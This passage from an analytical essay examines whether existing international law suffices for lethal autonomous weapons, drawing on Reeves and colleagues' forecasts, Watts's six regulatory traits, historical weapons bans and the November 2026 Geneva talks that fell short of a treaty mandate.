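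Other critics base a legal argument about conscience on the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the 1899 Hague peace conference. The clause provides that in cases that treaties don't cover, people remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. These critics argue that if the public finds it abhorrent for machines to choose whom to kill, the clause either forbids such weapons or obliges states to regulate them.

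On the podcast, Reeves listed appeals to the clause among the "losing arguments" but didn't explain why. The reason may be that he and Thurnher deny, in their 2013 essay, that humanity is a separate rule. Defenders of existing law can add that treaties already govern autonomous weapons, because distinction and the other rules apply to every weapon. I find that persuasive against the claim that the clause by itself bans autonomous weapons, particularly because there is no agreed way to measure public conscience. States can still treat public revulsion as a good reason to write a new treaty.

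### Which way the balance has moved

Reeves and Thurnher feared in 2013 that the law was tipping toward humanity. Modirzadeh, a Harvard law professor, describes a push in the opposite direction in *Violent, Vicious, and Fast*, a 2025 article in the same Harvard journal. A group of American military lawyers is preparing for a huge war against a rival such as China, in which junior officers may have to approve strikes without reliable communications or a lawyer's advice. Modirzadeh believes the lawyers act in good faith but argues that their interpretations "tilt the balance away from humanitarian restraint and toward military necessity".

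Their most influential text is a 2021 article by Charles Pede, then the Army's top lawyer, and Peter Hayden. They argue that 20 years of counterterrorism taught soldiers and the public to mistake cautious policies for legal duties. In training exercises, some commanders paused to work out who could approve a bomb, and missed their chance to strike the enemy. Pede and Hayden's complaint that soldiers had absorbed overly humane rules too well fits poorly with the prediction that armies will ignore such rules.

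Modirzadeh writes about targeting in general and about a movement rather than Reeves himself, but she draws repeatedly on posts and workshops from the Lieber Institute, which he founded. In one post, Nasu and Watts criticized the presumption of civilian status in the Pentagon's revised law of war manual. Schmitt's account of how an autonomous weapon could obey the law relies on a similar rule for cases of doubt. If lawyers this close to Reeves dispute how such a presumption should work, existing law offers less certain protection than his case against a ban requires.

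The military lawyers answer that they are restoring the law, not changing it. Pede and Hayden want soldiers to fight under "the law that is", without the policies added during earlier wars. They have a point, and Reeves and Thurnher made the same one about capture. Modirzadeh deliberately does not say whose reading is correct.

However, when Reeves and Thurnher asked critics to give states time, they offered policy as reassurance, and a government can drop a policy much more easily than it can leave a treaty. Modirzadeh notes that in March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that two Pentagon offices for reducing civilian harm would close.

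The dispute also affects Korpela's hopeful prediction about artillery, that the law will require more precision as weapons improve. Pede and Hayden deny that the use of smart bombs has become a legal norm and warn against carrying such expectations into a major war. The duty to choose the less harmful of two equally effective weapons supports Korpela's prediction, but it applies only where the choice is feasible, and Watts has urged states to "actively manage" the meaning of "feasible."

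## Whether a treaty could succeed

In their 2021 article, Reeves and colleagues call the prospects of a binding agreement "doubtful" because states have no common definition of an autonomous weapon, they disagree about what the rules should require, and the weapons resemble others that states have refused to regulate. Most of the article is a forecast of what states will do rather than an argument about what they should do, so a reader could accept the whole case for new rules and still agree with the forecast.

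### Definitions and substance

Reeves and colleagues think meaningful regulation is impossible until states share an understanding of the technology. That claim was always a little too strong, because the states that drafted the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions argued about the definition of a cluster munition until the final conference and still finished the treaty. The claim is weaker now because 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

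Disagreement over substance has held up better as an explanation for the lack of a treaty. When the article appeared, the United States, Britain and Russia opposed negotiating a treaty, which they called unnecessary and premature. Reeves and his colleagues expect the United States to keep rejecting limits that could reduce its ability to fight, especially if it believes that rivals would cheat. They note that the United States never ratified the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

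### Six clues from older weapons

For the third obstacle, Reeves and colleagues borrow a method from Sean Watts, who now co-directs the Lieber Institute's AI manual. In a 2015 article, Watts looked at past attempts to regulate weapons and identified six traits that seemed to affect whether states accepted and obeyed limits.

| Trait | States regulate more readily when the weapon... | Verdict on autonomous weapons |
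|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | offers little military advantage | Against regulation |
| Novelty | has no familiar ancestor | Unclear |
| Deployment | is not yet part of their arsenals | Unclear, depends on timing |
| Medical compatibility | causes wounds that medics cannot treat | No help to regulation |
| Disruptiveness | threatens the position of strong powers | Mixed |
| Notoriety | alarms the public | For regulation |

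The effectiveness of autonomous weapons is the clearest reason to doubt that a treaty could succeed. They could react faster than people, stay in the field longer and keep working where communications fail. The states best able to build them would therefore give up the most by signing a treaty.

The evidence on novelty is mixed. Armies accepted missiles as developments of the catapult, while states widely regulated chemical and biological weapons, which had no such precursor. But submarines and nuclear weapons were also new, and early attempts to regulate them failed.

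Whether autonomous weapons have already been deployed depends on how they are defined. At least 30 countries already had defensive systems that select their own targets, usually under human supervision. The US Army was developing ATLAS, a program meant to help combat vehicles find and engage targets at least three times faster than crews could by hand. Armies have used more of these weapons since 2021, which has probably made a treaty less likely to succeed.

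A bullet fired by a robot makes the same wound as one fired by a soldier, so medical compatibility gives states no reason to act. Disruptiveness might give them one. If all the major powers build autonomous weapons, their ranking may not change much, but a small country or an armed group could gain a lot. Reeves and colleagues suggest that this risk could persuade states to regulate sales and transfers. Such a treaty would be very different from the one campaigners want, but it is the only kind for which they identify a selfish motive among powerful states.

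To assess the weapons' notoriety, they cite a late 2018 Ipsos poll commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Across 26 countries, 61% of respondents opposed using the weapons, 22% supported it and the rest were unsure. In the United States, 52% were opposed. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became more supportive when they understood that the weapons would protect US troops. Governments would present the weapons as protecting their troops, so the 61% is a poor guide to how voters would react in a war.

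Reeves and colleagues conclude that attempts at regulation "may ultimately prove unsuccessful". They concede in a footnote that most of Watts's cases were attempts at a complete ban, whereas they think a legal framework is the most likely result for autonomous weapons. That fits poorly with their pessimism about any binding agreement. They also concede that Watts studied single kinds of weapon, while "autonomous weapon" covers everything from drones to missile defenses. In the same footnote they cite John Lewis, who argued in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2015 that autonomous weapons are open to international regulation, but they don't respond to his argument.

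A bigger problem is that Reeves and colleagues apply the method incompletely. They report Watts's view that medical compatibility has "impressive predictive value" and that notoriety is among the strongest indicators. For autonomous weapons, these two point in opposite directions, and they don't explain how to weigh one against the other. Watts also regarded three older principles as the main predictors of success: whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether it can discriminate between targets, and whether using it is honorable. Reeves and colleagues mention these principles but never apply them to autonomous weapons. The second and third are close to what campaigners complain about, so applying them might have made the forecast less gloomy.

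### The narrow window

Reeves and colleagues also seem less comfortable with existing law than their sentence about "strong arguments" suggests. They warn that states may have "only a very narrow window" to write rules before a new technology becomes cheap and widespread. Their example is Islamic State, which adapted commercial drones to drop bombs and in 2017 carried out 60 to more than 100 such attacks a month in Iraq and Syria.

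If existing law were enough in every respect, missing the window for a treaty would hardly matter. The two positions are consistent only if a treaty would mostly make existing duties more specific, for example by setting out which sensors a weapon needs to comply with the rule of distinction. Most of the provisions they list do this. On this reading, the general rules are adequate, but armies would still benefit from agreeing on the details early.

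They thought the high cost of AI would allow some time, because only states and very large companies could afford the data centers. That argument has since weakened, because a drone can run a model without a data center, even if developing the model requires one. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the Russian drone in the July 2026 strike steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

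### Crossbows, balloons and lasers

Two years later, on the West Point podcast, Reeves made a simpler argument from history. Pope Innocent II banned crossbows in 1139, states banned bombing from balloons in 1899, and a strong movement tried to ban military aircraft before the Second World War. All three attempts failed, so he suspected a ban on autonomous weapons would fail too.

Reeves's best example of a failed ban is the crossbow. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council forbade the use of crossbowmen and archers against Christians, but Christian armies went on using both. Richard the Lionheart died of a crossbow wound sixty years later. But the council had no inspectors and no treaty partners, and its ban did not protect non-Christians.

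Reeves described the 1899 declaration as a complete prohibition on aerial warfare, which overstates it. The states that joined agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years. They could still use balloons to watch the enemy. The time limit came from an American delegate, Captain William Crozier, who argued that future aircraft might be accurate enough to make war less destructive. Reeves and Thurnher made a very similar argument against a ban on autonomous weapons in 2013, but Crozier thought it justified a temporary ban. States renewed the declaration in 1907, but it applied only in wars where every belligerent had joined. Germany and France had not, so it didn't bind the air forces of the First World War.

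States never adopted a ban on military aircraft before the Second World War, so aircraft are not an example of a failed ban. Jurists drafted rules for air warfare at The Hague in 1923, but no government ratified them. Governments discussed abolishing bombers at the Geneva disarmament conference in the early 1930s, but Britain wanted to keep some for policing its empire, and Germany walked out in 1933.

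The three cases show, at most, that it is hard to ban a weapon that armies find very useful, a point already covered by Watts's first trait. They don't show that weapons bans fail in general. Even if technology always reaches the battlefield, as Reeves claims, a ban can still succeed later. Armies used poison gas widely in the First World War, and by 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Few people would call that treaty pointless, even though some governments have still used gas.

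Reeves's list also leaves out a success that his own article mentions. In 1995, states agreed by consensus to ban blinding lasers under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. No army had fielded the lasers yet, although the United States and others were apparently developing them. A preemptive ban is therefore possible, even in that forum.

The ban on blinding lasers was an easy case, though. The laser protocol covers only weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armies kept the lasers they use to measure distance and guide bombs, so they lost very little. Permanent blindness is also an injury that medics cannot treat. A ban on all autonomous weapons would take away far more, including drones that can fight through jamming, which have no obvious replacement. The laser protocol is good evidence that preemptive bans can work, but only weak evidence that this one would.

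On the podcast, Hitoshi Nasu offered Reeves a more recent comparison. He said critics once warned that remote pilots would kill recklessly because they would feel nothing, but a decade later nobody questioned the legality of military drones. However, a person chose the targets of those drones, so their acceptance is weak evidence that the public will accept machines that choose targets themselves.

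### Pressure for new law

Reeves and colleagues end the article by predicting "a new impetus" for legal limits if an army used autonomous weapons contrary to established law or if a non-state armed group acquired them.

The first deaths to attract wide attention didn't clearly meet either condition. In 2024, ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, though news outlets reported the incident only in 2026. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls these probably the first such killings, but there may have been earlier ones. In 2021, a UN panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones to attack militias autonomously (Perrin 2025, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International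 Law*), which the manufacturer disputes.

The July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia comes closer to meeting the article's first condition. The drone, which had no link to an operator, failed to clear a building on its way to a gas station's propane tanks and exploded near sheltering civilians. If the tanks served no military purpose, attacking them with any weapon was illegal, and Reeves's camp could fairly say that the strike didn't expose a gap in the existing rules.

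In August, the UN and the Red Cross again called for binding rules, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). They had already made a joint appeal in 2023, with a deadline of the end of 2026. Support in UN General Assembly votes has changed little since 2023. That year, the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly passed another in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed. The December 2025 vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, as recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In October 2026, after the Zaporizhzhia deaths, 163 states supported the committee's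 latest text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Support for these resolutions was already so high that it could hardly grow. Governments could also vote for them without taking on any obligation, because the resolutions are not binding. The 2025 resolution called on states to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), and a government can vote for that without wanting a treaty. The United States was not among the three opponents in 2024, yet it helped to block a treaty mandate two years later.

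Counts of states that want to negotiate are more informative. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to start negotiating from the existing draft. By November 2026, campaigners counted 98 that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The second count uses a looser criterion, so the real growth was probably smaller than the difference between the two. Perrin had judged in January 2025 that momentum toward a treaty appeared to be building, and he was right about the number of supporters. Reeves and colleagues focused more on who opposed a treaty.

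### Geneva, November 2026

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 and had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. They did not agree to start negotiations. Instead, they gave their group of experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

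*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how opponents weakened a proposed text over a week of talks. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. By Thursday evening, opponents had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday, the chair's screen showed a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. The text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about 2 a.m. on Saturday. Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by 3:30.

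Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the Associated Press also attributed the weaker agreement to Russian opposition (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, Arab News, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" (statement reproduced in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). That description is generous, because the experts have been meeting since 2017 and any party can still stop their text from becoming a protocol.

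The forecast has been right about the result so far, but only partly right about the reasons. States had agreed on a definition two months earlier. Delegates also tried the kind of treaty that Reeves and colleagues thought would win the most support. Løvold reports that one draft would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Russia still refused to negotiate. If a treaty made mostly of existing rules is unacceptable, the article was too optimistic about what a modest text could achieve.

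The consensus rule matters more here than most of Watts's traits do, because it lets any one government block a treaty, even if the other 127 support it. Russia maintains that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that any talks must take account of states' defense interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, according to JURIST. China's position is less clear. It earlier supported a ban only on use, and it abstained in the 2023 committee vote. In September 2026, Lex International named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the key opponents of negotiations, but not China.

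Supporters could leave the Geneva forum, as Løvold urges. Frustrated governments did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and both times they got a treaty without the United States, Russia or China. If that counts as success, a treaty on autonomous weapons could succeed within a few years. But it would bind only the countries willing to sign, which is the kind of treaty Reeves warned about when he spoke of lawfare. His side gained more evidence in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

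A narrower ban might attract more states. On 3 December 2026, *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, a post on the ICRC's law blog, called for a specific prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would be closer to the 1995 laser protocol, because armies could keep autonomous weapons that attack missiles, radars and tanks. But the laser protocol covered a weapon that armies could easily do without. The drones near Bakhmut targeted soldiers, and neither side in that war has much reason to stop using them.
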